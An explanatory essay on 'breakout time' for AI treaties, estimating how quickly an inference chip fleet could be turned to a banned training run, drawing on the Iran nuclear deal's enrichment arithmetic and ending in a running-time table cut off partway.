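# Breakout time for AI compute: how fast an inference fleet could be turned to a banned training run, and what would slow it

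## Why chips that serve AI models raise a breakout question

Breakout time is how long a party to an agreement would need, after deciding to break it, to produce what it forbids. For AI, this is the time from that decision to the completion of a training run above an agreed limit.

The term "breakout time" comes from nuclear arms control. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran wanted to keep the country at least a year away from having the material for a bomb, so that other governments would have a year to notice and respond. The deal left Iran with working centrifuges for civilian purposes, and the same machines could have enriched uranium further. AI chips raise a similar problem. Governments might agree to stop the training of more powerful models while people keep using existing ones, but most chips that run existing models can also train new ones.

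### Training, inference and the hardware for both

A large AI model is a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, chips run examples through the model, measure how far its output is from the desired output, and adjust the weights to reduce the error, repeating this for weeks or months. During inference, chips use the finished model to answer people's prompts, and the weights don't change. OpenAI serves around a billion people this way, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI and its hardware.

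Training and inference are both measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as a multiplication. A training run's size is measured in total FLOP, and a chip's speed in FLOP per second. The largest training run with a public estimate is that of xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Reinforcement learning is a form of training that depends on inference. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour those that scored well. Generating the attempts, known as rollouts, is inference. If the model writes sixteen answers to each maths problem, for example, the chips have to generate all sixteen before the developer can use that problem to adjust the weights. A data centre doing such a run can therefore spend much of its time on work that closely resembles answering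 customers.

Training and running AI models at scale requires AI chips, also called accelerators, because ordinary processors are far too slow. These chips include Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, and they cost tens of thousands of dollars each, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains. Operators mount them in servers and stack the servers in racks, cabinets within which the chips can exchange data very quickly. One widely used Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs. A frontier training run needs thousands of chips, so it needs many racks and a fast network between them. For many models, though, a single rack or less can hold a complete copy and answer prompts on its own.

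Because chips differ so much in speed, analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent, named after a chip that Nvidia launched in 2022. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* bases the conversion on the H100's rated speed on 8-bit numbers, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second. Its rated speed on 16-bit numbers, a more precise format common in training, is about half that, or roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts a TPUv7, one of Google's recent chips, as roughly 2.3 H100-equivalents.

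The unit measures only arithmetic. Memory and the speed of connections between chips also matter a great deal for inference, and they have improved faster than arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026 put one-year growth at 4.6-fold for agentic inference capacity (serving models that work through long tasks) and 2.6-fold for compute. Epoch AI therefore treats the conversions as approximate, and as most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. This suits a breakout estimate, which concerns how fast a fleet could train.

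### What an agreement might permit

Several people have drafted limits on AI training, though nobody has yet negotiated one. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that regards AI far beyond human ability as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The ceiling is low by present standards. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as much compute, and training Grok 4 took about five hundred times as much. People could still use existing models. To check that they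 weren't also doing prohibited training, the coalition would locate the world's AI chips and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. It would also restrict research into better algorithms, because these would let a developer get more capability from the same number of operations.

Scher and colleagues argue that controlling training and leaving inference alone works only if the halt comes before anyone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe merely by running. After that, inference would need controls too, and those would be more intrusive. An early halt also leaves the chips intact, so a country could use them to restart training. Scher and colleagues consider the objection that this makes breakout time too short, because a country that decided to flout the agreement might succeed before others could stop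 it. They estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if the coalition instead decommissioned the chips and the factories that make them. They still favor keeping the chips, because they want to preserve the benefits of existing AI and are somewhat optimistic about verification backed by political will. The case for this compromise depends heavily on how long a country with its chips intact would need, but they do not estimate that time when discussing the objection.

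*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction, proposes a different bargain. Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, outlines it in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that each side's auditors may inspect. Training continues there, but only up to a capability ceiling that the two governments raise together at the same rate. The plan also forbids any serious AI work outside the audited sites. In the scenario, the ceiling reaches the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s and stays there for years while researchers work on safety.

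Alexander reports the plan's estimate that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a state secretly using the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. This resembles a breakout time, but it covers only hidden chips. A government that seized its own declared data centres and expelled the auditors would have about 65 times as many, so the estimate is a poor guide to how long an open breach would take. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement raised a variant that would limit the supply of chips and let research on algorithms continue, which would make the size of the fleet the main safeguard. The commenter guessed that this might gain 15 to 30 years.

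A September 2026 proposal for an AI pause makes the most open use of the Iran deal's measure, breakout time. It would cap models at a level from which a skilled, well-funded team would still need two to three years to reach gravely dangerous capabilities. It would also ban research into more efficient algorithms and limit how many chips any one owner may hold. The supervising authority could later tighten both the capability cap and the chip limit, even ordering owners to delete models it had once allowed.

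MIRI's November 2025 draft conceded that the political will for it did not exist. The political setting has partly shifted since then. In the summer of 2026, AI companies paused some of their own work and prominent people in the industry called for a slower pace, and in September the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI. That dialogue is still far from a cap on training runs, but if talks did turn to limits, negotiators would soon have to decide how many chips each side could safely keep running, while the stock of chips grows every quarter.

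### How many chips there are

No one has counted the world's AI chips directly, so the best public estimates rely on financial reports, company disclosures and similar evidence. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative sales at about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Fewer were running, since a chip can wait months between sale and installation. The operating stock was about 16 million if that lag was one quarter, and about 12 million if it was two. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar figure of 17.1 million, though the two estimates may well draw on overlapping data.

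Those numbers are already out of date. If the total grew 2.6-fold in 2026, in line with Epoch AI's figure for the growth of compute capacity, the 20 million would become about 52 million by the end of the year. A calculation from yearly additions gives a similar total. The stock tripled during 2025, so roughly 13 million of the 20 million arrived that year, and Epoch AI finds that additions have been growing about 2.5-fold a year. On that trend, 2026 would add another 33 million or so, for a total of 53 million. The two estimates are not independent, because both start from Epoch AI's sales data. Epoch AI also sees hints of a slowdown, though they are not yet statistically significant. Allowing for the same installation lags, about 30 to 40 million H100-equivalents would be in operation at the end of 2026.

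The stock is concentrated, which makes it easier to monitor. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of it in the last quarter of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Since 2022, about 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If those shares hold for the stock as a whole, China has around 5 million H100-equivalents and the United States more than 35 million. The same rules would therefore leave the two countries with very different breakout times.

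Individual developers hold much smaller fleets. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents (90% interval: 1.25 to 2.2 million), Anthropic about 1.2 million and Meta's frontier laboratory about 1 million. A fleet of 1 million is therefore about what one leading company had in 2025, and it would be only about 2% of all the chips sold by the end of 2026. Epoch AI concludes that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half of the world's operating compute. The rest served smaller developers, cloud customers and other products, such as the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social networks. Much of that hardware is of the same kind, so counting only the best-known laboratories' chips would miss much of what a government could commandeer.

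The share of the stock that runs inference today is harder to establish. The best evidence covers only OpenAI. Epoch AI infers from reported figures that OpenAI used about half its compute for inference in 2025 and the rest for research and training, which had taken the larger share the year before. The only estimates for the whole industry are commercial. Activant Capital's *Inference is Accelerating* (2026) puts inference at about two thirds of all AI compute, up from one third in 2023. Futurum (2026) estimates that training takes 41.4% of one category of infrastructure spending, which leaves a little under 59% for inference. But that estimate counts dollars, not chips, and the category totals only about $39 billion, while yearly spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion. This evidence is weak, but it reasonably supports a share between half and two thirds. With 30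 to 40 million H100-equivalents operating, that gives an inference fleet of 15 to 27 million.

Even the top of that range is probably too low for estimating breakout. Owners currently choose how to split their chips between training and inference, and a ban on large training runs would change that choice. Laboratories would have to put the chips they now use to develop models to other work, mostly inference. Many of these chips are already in networks built for training, which would stay in place unless the agreement required the owners to remove them.

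## How the Iran deal's one-year figure was calculated

The Iran deal's negotiators also had to decide which machines could stay in place. American officials judged the proposed limits on Iran's equipment and uranium stock against a target of one year to enrich enough uranium for a single bomb. Most of the arithmetic is simple enough to repeat, and the result depends heavily on a few assumptions.

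### Measuring enrichment

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Power reactors typically run on low-enriched uranium, which is less than 20% uranium-235, while bombs typically need about 90%. Iran enriches uranium in gas centrifuges, machines that spin uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the slightly heavier uranium-238 collects towards the outside. A single centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so engineers connect roughly 170 of them in a cascade, where each stage passes slightly richer gas to the next.

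The unit of this effort is the separative work unit, or SWU. The number of units a job takes depends on the amounts of feed, product and waste and on the share of uranium-235 in each:

SWU = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln(x / (1 − x))

Here P, W and F are the kilograms of product, waste and feed, and p, w and f are their shares of uranium-235. Making one kilogram of uranium enriched to 90% from natural uranium, with waste that is 0.3% uranium-235, takes about 218 kg of feed and 193 SWU.

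The other input is the amount of product. Most analysts use the "significant quantity" set by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Its Safeguards Glossary defines this as the approximate amount of material with which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded", including an allowance for losses in manufacture. For highly enriched uranium, it is 25 kg of uranium-235. Some analysts instead count 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium, which contains slightly less uranium-235. Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the agency, uses about 27 kg of weapons-grade uranium in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*. By the formula above, 25 kg takes about 4,800 SWU and 27 kg about 5,200. Heinonen rounds the figure to 5,000.

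### From the limits to twelve months

Before the deal Iran had about 19,500 centrifuges at its two main enrichment plants, Natanz and Fordow, according to the Belfer Center's *The Iran Nuclear Deal* (2024). All but 1,000 were IR-1s, a first-generation design, and about half of the total were enriching uranium. The deal let Iran enrich with 5,060 IR-1s at Natanz for ten years and keep another 1,044 at Fordow that it could not use on uranium. For 15 years its stock of low-enriched uranium could not exceed the equivalent of 300 kg of hexafluoride gas at 3.67% uranium-235. It had held about 7.6 tonnes of such gas.

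The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016) estimates that an IR-1 does 0.9 to 1 SWU a year. The 5,060 machines would therefore do between 4,500 and 5,060 SWU a year. Starting from natural uranium, they would need 12 to 13 months to do 5,000 SWU.

Iran would have a head start, however, because some of its uranium was already enriched. In 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235. Reaching 4% means removing about 825 of the other atoms, and getting from 4% to 90% means removing only about 167 more. Brookings' *Based on breakout timelines, the world is better off* puts the step from natural uranium to about 4% at 60 to 70% of the work for a bomb. For this reason, two Princeton researchers quoted by the American think tank FPRI call low-enriched uranium "stored enrichment work."

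A bomb takes roughly 1,000 kg of low-enriched gas, so the permitted 300 kg is about 30% of what Iran would need. If about 65% of the enrichment work on that portion is already done, the stock saves a fifth of the total work, or about 1,000 SWU. The table shows the effect for 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges at two rates of output. The lower rate, 0.8 SWU a year per machine, is the average that Lincy and Milhollin (2025) derive in *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* from pre-2016 production data.

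| Low-enriched gas at the start | Work remaining | Time at 1 SWU per machine | Time at 0.8 SWU per machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 SWU | 12 months | 15 months |
| 300 kg | about 4,000 SWU | 9.5 months | 12 months |
| 1,000 kg or more | about 1,750 SWU | 4 months | 5 months |

The US government said that Iran would need more than 12 months under the deal's limits. With 300 kg in stock, that holds only if the centrifuges run at the lower rate or Iran loses time elsewhere. It might well lose time, since its engineers would have to rearrange cascades for higher enrichment, some machines would break, and some material would be wasted. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) lists all of these among the reasons estimates differ. The *New York Times* reported in 2015 that the US government ran a cascade of IR-1s to test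 its assumptions about their performance. Heinonen, whose estimates were shorter than the official target, still wanted to know what parameters US officials had used.

Estimates of breakout time could differ widely even with similar inputs. Heinonen estimated seven to eight months for 6,500 IR-1s and 500 kg of gas. The Institute for Science and International Security calculated a year for 6,000 IR-1s and the same stock, as FPRI reports. An 8% difference in the number of machines can't explain that gap, so most of it must come from assumptions about how well the machines and cascades would work.

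The same method roughly reproduces the figure from before the deal. Heinonen estimated that Iran's roughly 9,000 operating IR-1s would need six to seven months with natural uranium, but only three with the low-enriched gas it had in stock. The Arms Control Association gives two to three months for the period before the 2013 interim agreement, when Iran also held about 200 kg of gas enriched to 20%. The deal's two main limits together lengthened breakout from three months to twelve. Cutting the operating centrifuges from 9,000 to 5,060 made it about 1.8 times as long, and cutting the stock made it about 2.3 times as long.

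The stock limit contributed more, but it was also easier to break. Albright (2015), in *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)*, his testimony to the US Senate, calculated that about 5,000 IR-1s would produce 100 kg of low-enriched gas a month. To stay within the limit, Iran would have to dilute, sell or otherwise dispose of a third of its allowance every month. FPRI warned that Iran might stop doing this and blame an industrial accident. Three months without disposal would double the stock to 600 kg and, by the arithmetic in the table, shorten breakout from twelve months to nine. To get the same effect from machines, Iran would have to install more of them, which is much harder to explain as an accident.

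### The dispute over stored centrifuges

The deal let Iran keep its other 13,000 or so centrifuges, which it disconnected and stored at Natanz under IAEA monitoring. Alan Kuperman, a professor at the University of Texas, called it "laughable" to assume that Iran would leave them in storage during a breakout.

Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* accepts that Iran would try to use its stored centrifuges, but argues that technicians need a long time to install and balance thousands of them, and that centrifuges tend to break if this is rushed. In its two fastest years, from November 2011 to November 2013, Iran installed about 11,000 centrifuges. Inspectors would also quickly notice if thousands of them left storage.

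This answer is good for the IR-1s but weaker for the 1,000 IR-2ms. An IR-2m, a second-generation design, does about 3.7 SWU a year in a working cascade, so the 1,000 machines could add about 3,700 SWU a year to an IR-1 fleet that produced at most 5,060. The official twelve-month estimate excluded them. The Institute for Science and International Security thought Iran would probably reinstall them, and estimated breakout at seven months if it did.

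A rough check supports the seven months. At its pace of 2011 to 2013, Iran could install 1,000 machines in a little over two months. If the IR-2ms came into service steadily over that time and the 5,060 IR-1s ran at 0.8 SWU each, the combined fleet would finish the remaining 4,000 SWU in just under seven months. Iran's later behaviour suggests a slower pace, but it is a poor test because Iran was not racing for a bomb. According to Lincy and Milhollin, Iran announced in July 2020 that it would move advanced centrifuges into the main Natanz plant, then started one cascade of 174 IR-2ms in November and another in January.

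American officials considered disabling the stored machines so that Iran could not restart them quickly. FPRI notes that the only precedent was North Korea, which reversed many such steps faster than expected. Analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security could not identify even a hypothetical method of disabling them that would take more than six months to undo. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Iran's Breakout Time Drops Below Administration Benchmarks* reports that Iranian officials said in 2016 they were ready to reinstall dismantled centrifuges quickly if the other parties broke their commitments.

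Destroying the machines would also have had a drawback. Centrifuges wear out, and the deal let Iran draw replacements from storage. In exchange, Iran suspended production of new IR-1s unless its spares fell below 500. Brookings argues that without those spares, Iran would have demanded a factory to make new ones, and legitimate production could have hidden purchases for a secret plant. This is a strong argument, but it applies mainly to the IR-1s, because Iran had no IR-2ms in service under the deal and so needed no spares for them.

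The question came up again when the United States and Iran tried to revive the deal in 2021 and 2022. By then Iran had many more advanced centrifuges. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that breakout would take only five to six months if Iran stored them instead of destroying them, according to JNS's *Iran accelerated its deployment of advanced centrifuges*. *Iran's Short Breakout Time Under JCPOA 2.0* (Misztal and Ruhe, 2022) argued that a revived deal would delay Iran only half as much as the original unless Iran shipped out or destroyed the centrifuges. Limits on AI chips would raise the same question about chips that their owners switch off or store.

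### Time to build the bomb

Breakout time ends when a country has enough enriched uranium gas for a bomb. Iran would still have to turn the gas into metal, shape the metal into a core, combine it with explosives and a firing system, and fit the result to a missile. Former US officials told reporters that these steps might take about a year, and a leaked Israeli assessment of June 2020 gave six months for the uranium but two years for a weapon. The Arms Control Association, which cites both estimates, concludes that people who confuse breakout with a finished weapon exaggerate how urgent the danger is.

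Still, there is a reason to count only the time needed for enrichment. Enrichment takes large plants full of centrifuges, which inspectors can watch and aircraft can bomb. Making the other parts of a weapon takes only laboratories, and Lincy and Milhollin note that Iran could do that work in secret while it enriched the uranium. Other governments might still have a year after the enrichment ended, but they would know much less about where to intervene.

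The IAEA has its own measure for part of this later work. In its glossary, conversion time is how long a state would need to turn nuclear material into the metal components of a bomb. (For AI chips the phrase has another meaning, the time needed to make an inference fleet ready for training.) The IAEA gives these ranges:

- 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal
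- 1 to 3 weeks for their oxides and other unirradiated compounds and mixtures
- 1 to 3 months for plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel
- 3 to 12 months for natural and low-enriched uranium.

These estimates assume that the state already has the necessary plants, has tested its methods and has built the rest of the weapon. They leave out the time to move the material and assemble the device.

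The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the agency uses conversion time to set how quickly inspectors must be able to detect missing material, and that the two times should roughly match. Inspectors therefore need to check highly enriched uranium far more often than natural uranium. The agency's inspection goal for each site has a timeliness component, which covers the periodic checks needed to conclude that nobody abruptly removed a significant quantity during the year. A separate quantity component covers losses over a whole accounting period, including gradual removals.

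Heinonen applies similar reasoning to breakout in the Washington Institute paper, dividing the time available into detection time and action time. If Iran broke the deal openly, inspectors would notice within about two weeks, and the agency's board would need another week or two to act. If Iran tried to hide the breach, laboratory analysis of dust and other samples would take at least two months, and a second round at least one more. This would leave about nine months of a twelve-month breakout for sanctions, negotiation or force, but only about four of a seven-month one.

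FPRI doubts that the extra months would help much, because bombing the plants would take a few weeks at most and a government already racing for a bomb would be unlikely to give in to diplomacy. It suggests that a short breakout time might even deter Iran better, because Iran's leaders would expect an immediate attack. Albright answers that with too little time, force becomes the only option. They disagree about how Iran's leaders would behave, which calculations of enrichment capacity can't settle.

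### Other objections to the measure

Analysts often base breakout estimates on worst-case assumptions. Lincy and Milhollin call their figures theoretical minimums that assume every centrifuge runs continuously. It is also pessimistic to assume that a country would break out for a single bomb, because having one untested weapon would invite attack without deterring it. FPRI distinguishes the nominal breakout time, for one bomb, from an effective one, in which Iran makes enough uranium to be reasonably sure of a usable weapon after a test. It thinks two bombs' worth would be enough only if the first test succeeded, and notes that North Korea's first two tests failed. If Iran needed three bombs' worth, 5,060 IR-1s would take about three years.

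The official twelve-month figure, however, was not a consistent worst case. It counted only one bomb, which made it shorter, but it also assumed the stored IR-2m centrifuges would stay in storage, which made it longer. It is therefore hard to say whether the figure was too cautious or too hopeful.

Secret plants are a more serious problem, because the calculation covers only the sites Iran had declared. According to the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*, American intelligence agencies thought Iran would more likely build a bomb at hidden sites, a route known as sneak-out. Lincy and Milhollin write that no country has ever seized material under inspection and raced openly for a bomb. They calculate that 3,000 IR-2m centrifuges in a secret hall could make one bomb's worth of material from natural uranium in four months, and 3,000 newer IR-6s could do it in two and a half. On the same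 assumptions, 3,000 IR-1s would take 20 months. The hall would cover about twice the area of an ice hockey rink.

To guard against sneak-out, the deal let the IAEA monitor the production of centrifuge parts and demand access to a suspect site within 24 days. Albright thought Iran could not hide thousands of centrifuges in that time but might clear out a plant with a few hundred advanced ones. The twelve-month figure therefore described what Iran could do with its known equipment, and it was useful only if the inspectors were right about how much equipment Iran had.

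Better centrifuges would also have shortened breakout time during the deal itself. Under Iran's plan for the deal's later years, which the Associated Press obtained in 2016, Iran would replace the IR-1s with 2,500 to 3,500 more powerful machines by the end of year 13. With two cascades of still newer models, total output would reach about 14,600 SWU a year, roughly three times the original limit. The Institute for Science and International Security therefore divided the twelve-month breakout time by three to get four months, though it conceded that such simple scaling may underestimate the time. Even so, the plan contradicts a claim in *Appendix D* that Iran's enrichment capacity would stay the same in those years. Albright thought that breakout might take only days once the limits on stock and enrichment level also ended after year 15.

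Defenders of the deal did not deny that its effect would fade. Brookings judged ten years with a breakout time of at least a year clearly better than the two to three months Iran already needed. It also noted that the deal blocked the plutonium route to a bomb for much longer.

### Iran's breakout time since 2018

The United States left the deal in May 2018. Iran kept to the limits for another year, and in January 2019 the head of US intelligence, Dan Coats, still gave a breakout time of about twelve months. From mid-2019 Iran exceeded one limit after another. By late February 2020 breakout had fallen to 3.8 months (range 3.1 to 4.6), according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks* (2020). That June the Arms Control Association put published estimates at three to six months. Iran was running only about 1,000 more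 IR-1s than the deal allowed, plus several hundred advanced machines. Its stock had changed more, growing to 1,088 kg of low-enriched uranium, more than enough for a bomb. This fits the bottom row of the table, which gives four to five months for the permitted centrifuges with ample low-enriched gas.

Iran announced its breaches in advance and let inspectors record them, instead of making the dash that the negotiators had planned for. The Arms Control Association read the breaches as pressure on the other parties to lift sanctions. Those governments had ample warning but did not get Iran to return to the limits.

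Iran began enriching uranium to 20% in January 2021 and to 60% that April. In *Iran's Recent, Irreversible Nuclear Advances*, Albright and Burkhard estimated that breakout time was about one month around the time of that year's presidential election. Enriching uranium to 60% takes more than 90% of the work needed to reach weapons grade. Lincy and Milhollin calculated that Iran needed only 96 SWU to turn 60% uranium into enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, compared with about 4,000 SWU from natural uranium. By May 2025 its plants could do about 130 SWU a day, so it could make enough for five bombs within about a week.

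In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, destroying or badly damaging every enrichment plant except one at Isfahan that inspectors had never visited, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* (2026). The attacks also ended the monitoring on which breakout estimates relied. Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, estimated that this was enough for up to ten bombs, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. In June 2026 the agency called its checks on Iran's enriched uranium "long overdue according to standard safeguards practice", the Financial Express' *Where is Iran's enriched uranium?* (2026) reports.

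By then a second war had begun, in late February 2026, and nuclear sites had been attacked again. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) reports that the agency said in a report of 13 November that it still could not verify where the 440.9 kg was or what state it was in. The agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, and it did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reports that Grossi said five days later that Iran had provided no information about its declared material since June 2025.

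A breakout estimate depends on how many centrifuges work and how much uranium is usable, and inspectors cannot currently confirm either. After the 2025 strikes, Lincy and Milhollin adapted their timetable to cover several scenarios. The estimates vary widely because the 60% uranium needs so little further enrichment. If Iran can reach that stock and still has one working cascade of 174 IR-6 centrifuges, it could make enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb in about a month. If it has no working cascade, the time depends mostly on how quickly it can build one.

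## Defining the clock and calculating the running time

The breakout clock for Iran ended at a fixed amount of uranium, but nobody has set a comparable quantity for AI. Anyone estimating breakout time for an AI agreement has to decide what starts the clock, what stops it, and what the violator already has at the start. Depending on those choices, the estimate for the same fleet of chips can be less than an hour or several years.

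### What ends the clock

An agreement can limit either the amount of computation or the level of ability. MIRI's draft limits computation, banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training above 10²³ FLOP. Post-training is further training of a finished model, and under the draft it includes any training of a model that predates the agreement. For a run above 10²² FLOP, a developer must submit its code and data beforehand and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

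The post-training limit covers models that already exist. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many of their developers had released the weights publicly, so an agreement couldn't stop people from using them, but it might stop anyone from greatly improving them.

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit capability directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They chose FLOP because operations are fairly easy to define and count. The draft counts operations either as their 16-bit equivalent or in the format used, whichever total is higher, so a developer can't get under a threshold by switching to less precise arithmetic.

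At the speeds used later in this section, 1 million H100-equivalents would pass MIRI's 10²⁴ FLOP limit in about 42 minutes. That time is a poor measure of danger, because MIRI deliberately set the limit below the level at which it expects models to be dangerous, and a run that barely exceeded it would probably produce a model weaker than those people already have. The draft's notes describe breakout as an attempt to create superintelligence before anyone else can stop it. So even under MIRI's FLOP limits, breakout time should be measured to the point where someone reaches a capability, and the estimator still has to guess how large a run that would take.

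FLOP is also an unreliable guide to capability. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes the disappointment that followed OpenAI's release of GPT-4.5, a very large model, in February 2025. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed that OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. Earlier GPT models had each been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before. GPT-5, released in summer 2025, did not continue that pattern, which would have required about 10²⁷ FLOP.

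The September 2026 proposal avoids this problem by stopping the clock when an AI reaches a specified capability. It names two such capabilities. One is full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI develops its own successors without human help. The other is the ability to carry out biological attacks on people, for instance by helping someone create and release a new virus. Negotiators would work backwards from these capabilities to decide which models they could permit while still meeting the target of two to three years.

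The target is three years mainly because the estimate is so uncertain. The author wants to be confident of at least one real year, so that slow institutions have time to react, and worries that aiming for only one year could yield just four months. One year is admittedly a somewhat arbitrary minimum, but one reason given for it is that many organisations hold their top-level meetings once a year.

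This target would rule out some models that already exist. The author guesses that full self-improvement is one to two years away at current rates, and so wants companies to destroy the weights of at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. A violator could still start from the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and which the author puts six to eight months behind the leaders. Adding that lag to the one to two years gives about 1.5 to 2.7 years, so deleting the best models would meet the two-year minimum only if self-improvement is towards the far end of the author's guess. Otherwise, limits on chips would have to provide the remaining time.

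The proposal suggests that a pause permitting GPT-6 and N chips per owner might have about the same breakout time as one permitting the weaker Fable 5.0 and 2N chips per owner. For this to hold, starting with GPT-6 would have to halve the computation still needed, and doubling the chips would have to halve the time. The proposal presents the ratio as an illustration, without measurements. The second condition is doubtful because some experiments can't start until others finish, and researchers need time to interpret the results. If doubling the chips saves less than half the time, the pause with Fable 5.0 and 2N chips has the longer breakout time, and limiting models lengthens breakout time more than the ratio implies.

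The limits would also change with events. If someone leaked a method that made training algorithms 20% more efficient, the authority might order the deletion of a permitted model 20% more powerful than its predecessor, leaving the predecessor as the new ceiling. If someone released an open-weight model above the ceiling, the authority couldn't recall it and would instead cut the number of chips each owner could hold.

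A capability is the better endpoint in principle, because it is what the agreement is meant to prevent. But the estimate of two to three years depends on one person's guess about the pace of research, and other analysts have no formula for checking it. With a FLOP endpoint, anyone can recalculate the time, but the result doesn't show whether a run of that size would be dangerous.

### What starts the clock, and what the violator already has

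Breakout time starts with the decision to break the agreement, which outsiders will rarely see. They are more likely to notice a later act, such as a government expelling inspectors or a company suddenly cutting off its customers. Before then, the violator's engineers can write training software, collect data and plan network changes while the chips keep serving users. Suppose conversion (making the fleet ready to train) took 30 days and nobody noticed, and the training run then took 15. Breakout time would be 45 days, but other governments would have at most 15 days' warning.

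The violator's starting position can matter as much as the size of the fleet. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a MIRI research agenda (Barnett and Scher, 2025), lists as an open question how long an actor would need to make AI chips, build a data centre or reach a given capability from different starting points. Epoch AI's estimates of how long AI developers wait for new computing capacity give a rough answer for hardware: about six months to buy chips, one to two years to build a data centre, and four to five years to build an advanced chip factory from scratch. A country that already runs a large inference fleet can skip all of these steps.

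The violator may also have good models to start from. It can continue training one of these instead of repeating the computation that went into it, much as Iran could start from low-enriched uranium. The saving is harder to calculate than in Iran's case, because a violator that wants a much larger model, or one with a different design, may have to train most or all of the weights from scratch.

Breakout time also depends on whether the violator already knows how to train the model. According to Epoch AI, less than half of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest went to research and experiments. A violator repeating a method it has already tested needs only the final run, but one that has to work out a new method might need more than twice as much compute in total, plus time to learn from each experiment.

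Algorithms would continue to improve unless the agreement stopped the research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability has been falling by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 5.6 × 10²⁵ in two years, cutting the running time to a ninth. Progress can also come in jumps. The same research estimates that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

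### The formula and an example

Once an estimator has chosen a run and a fleet, the rest is one line of arithmetic:

breakout time = conversion time + C / (N × s × u)

The second term is the running time. C is the size of the run in FLOP, N is the number of chips in H100-equivalents, s is the peak speed of one H100 in FLOP per second, and u is utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve during training. Utilisation is well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. The calculation has the same form as the one for Iran, with FLOP in place of separative work and chips in place of centrifuges.

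The example fleet below has 1 million H100-equivalents. Each has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the H100's rated speed at 16-bit precision, and runs at 40% utilisation. The fleet's useful speed is therefore 10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4, or 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second. The banned run takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. At that speed, the run takes 1.25 million seconds, or about 14.5 days.

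Three million H100-equivalents would finish the training run in about five days. A single company may have had that many by late 2026. OpenAI had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as the year before. The table gives running times for both fleets, excluding the time needed to convert them from inference to training.

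| Size of run | 1 million H100-equivalents | 3 million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI's limit) | 42 minutes | 14 minutes |
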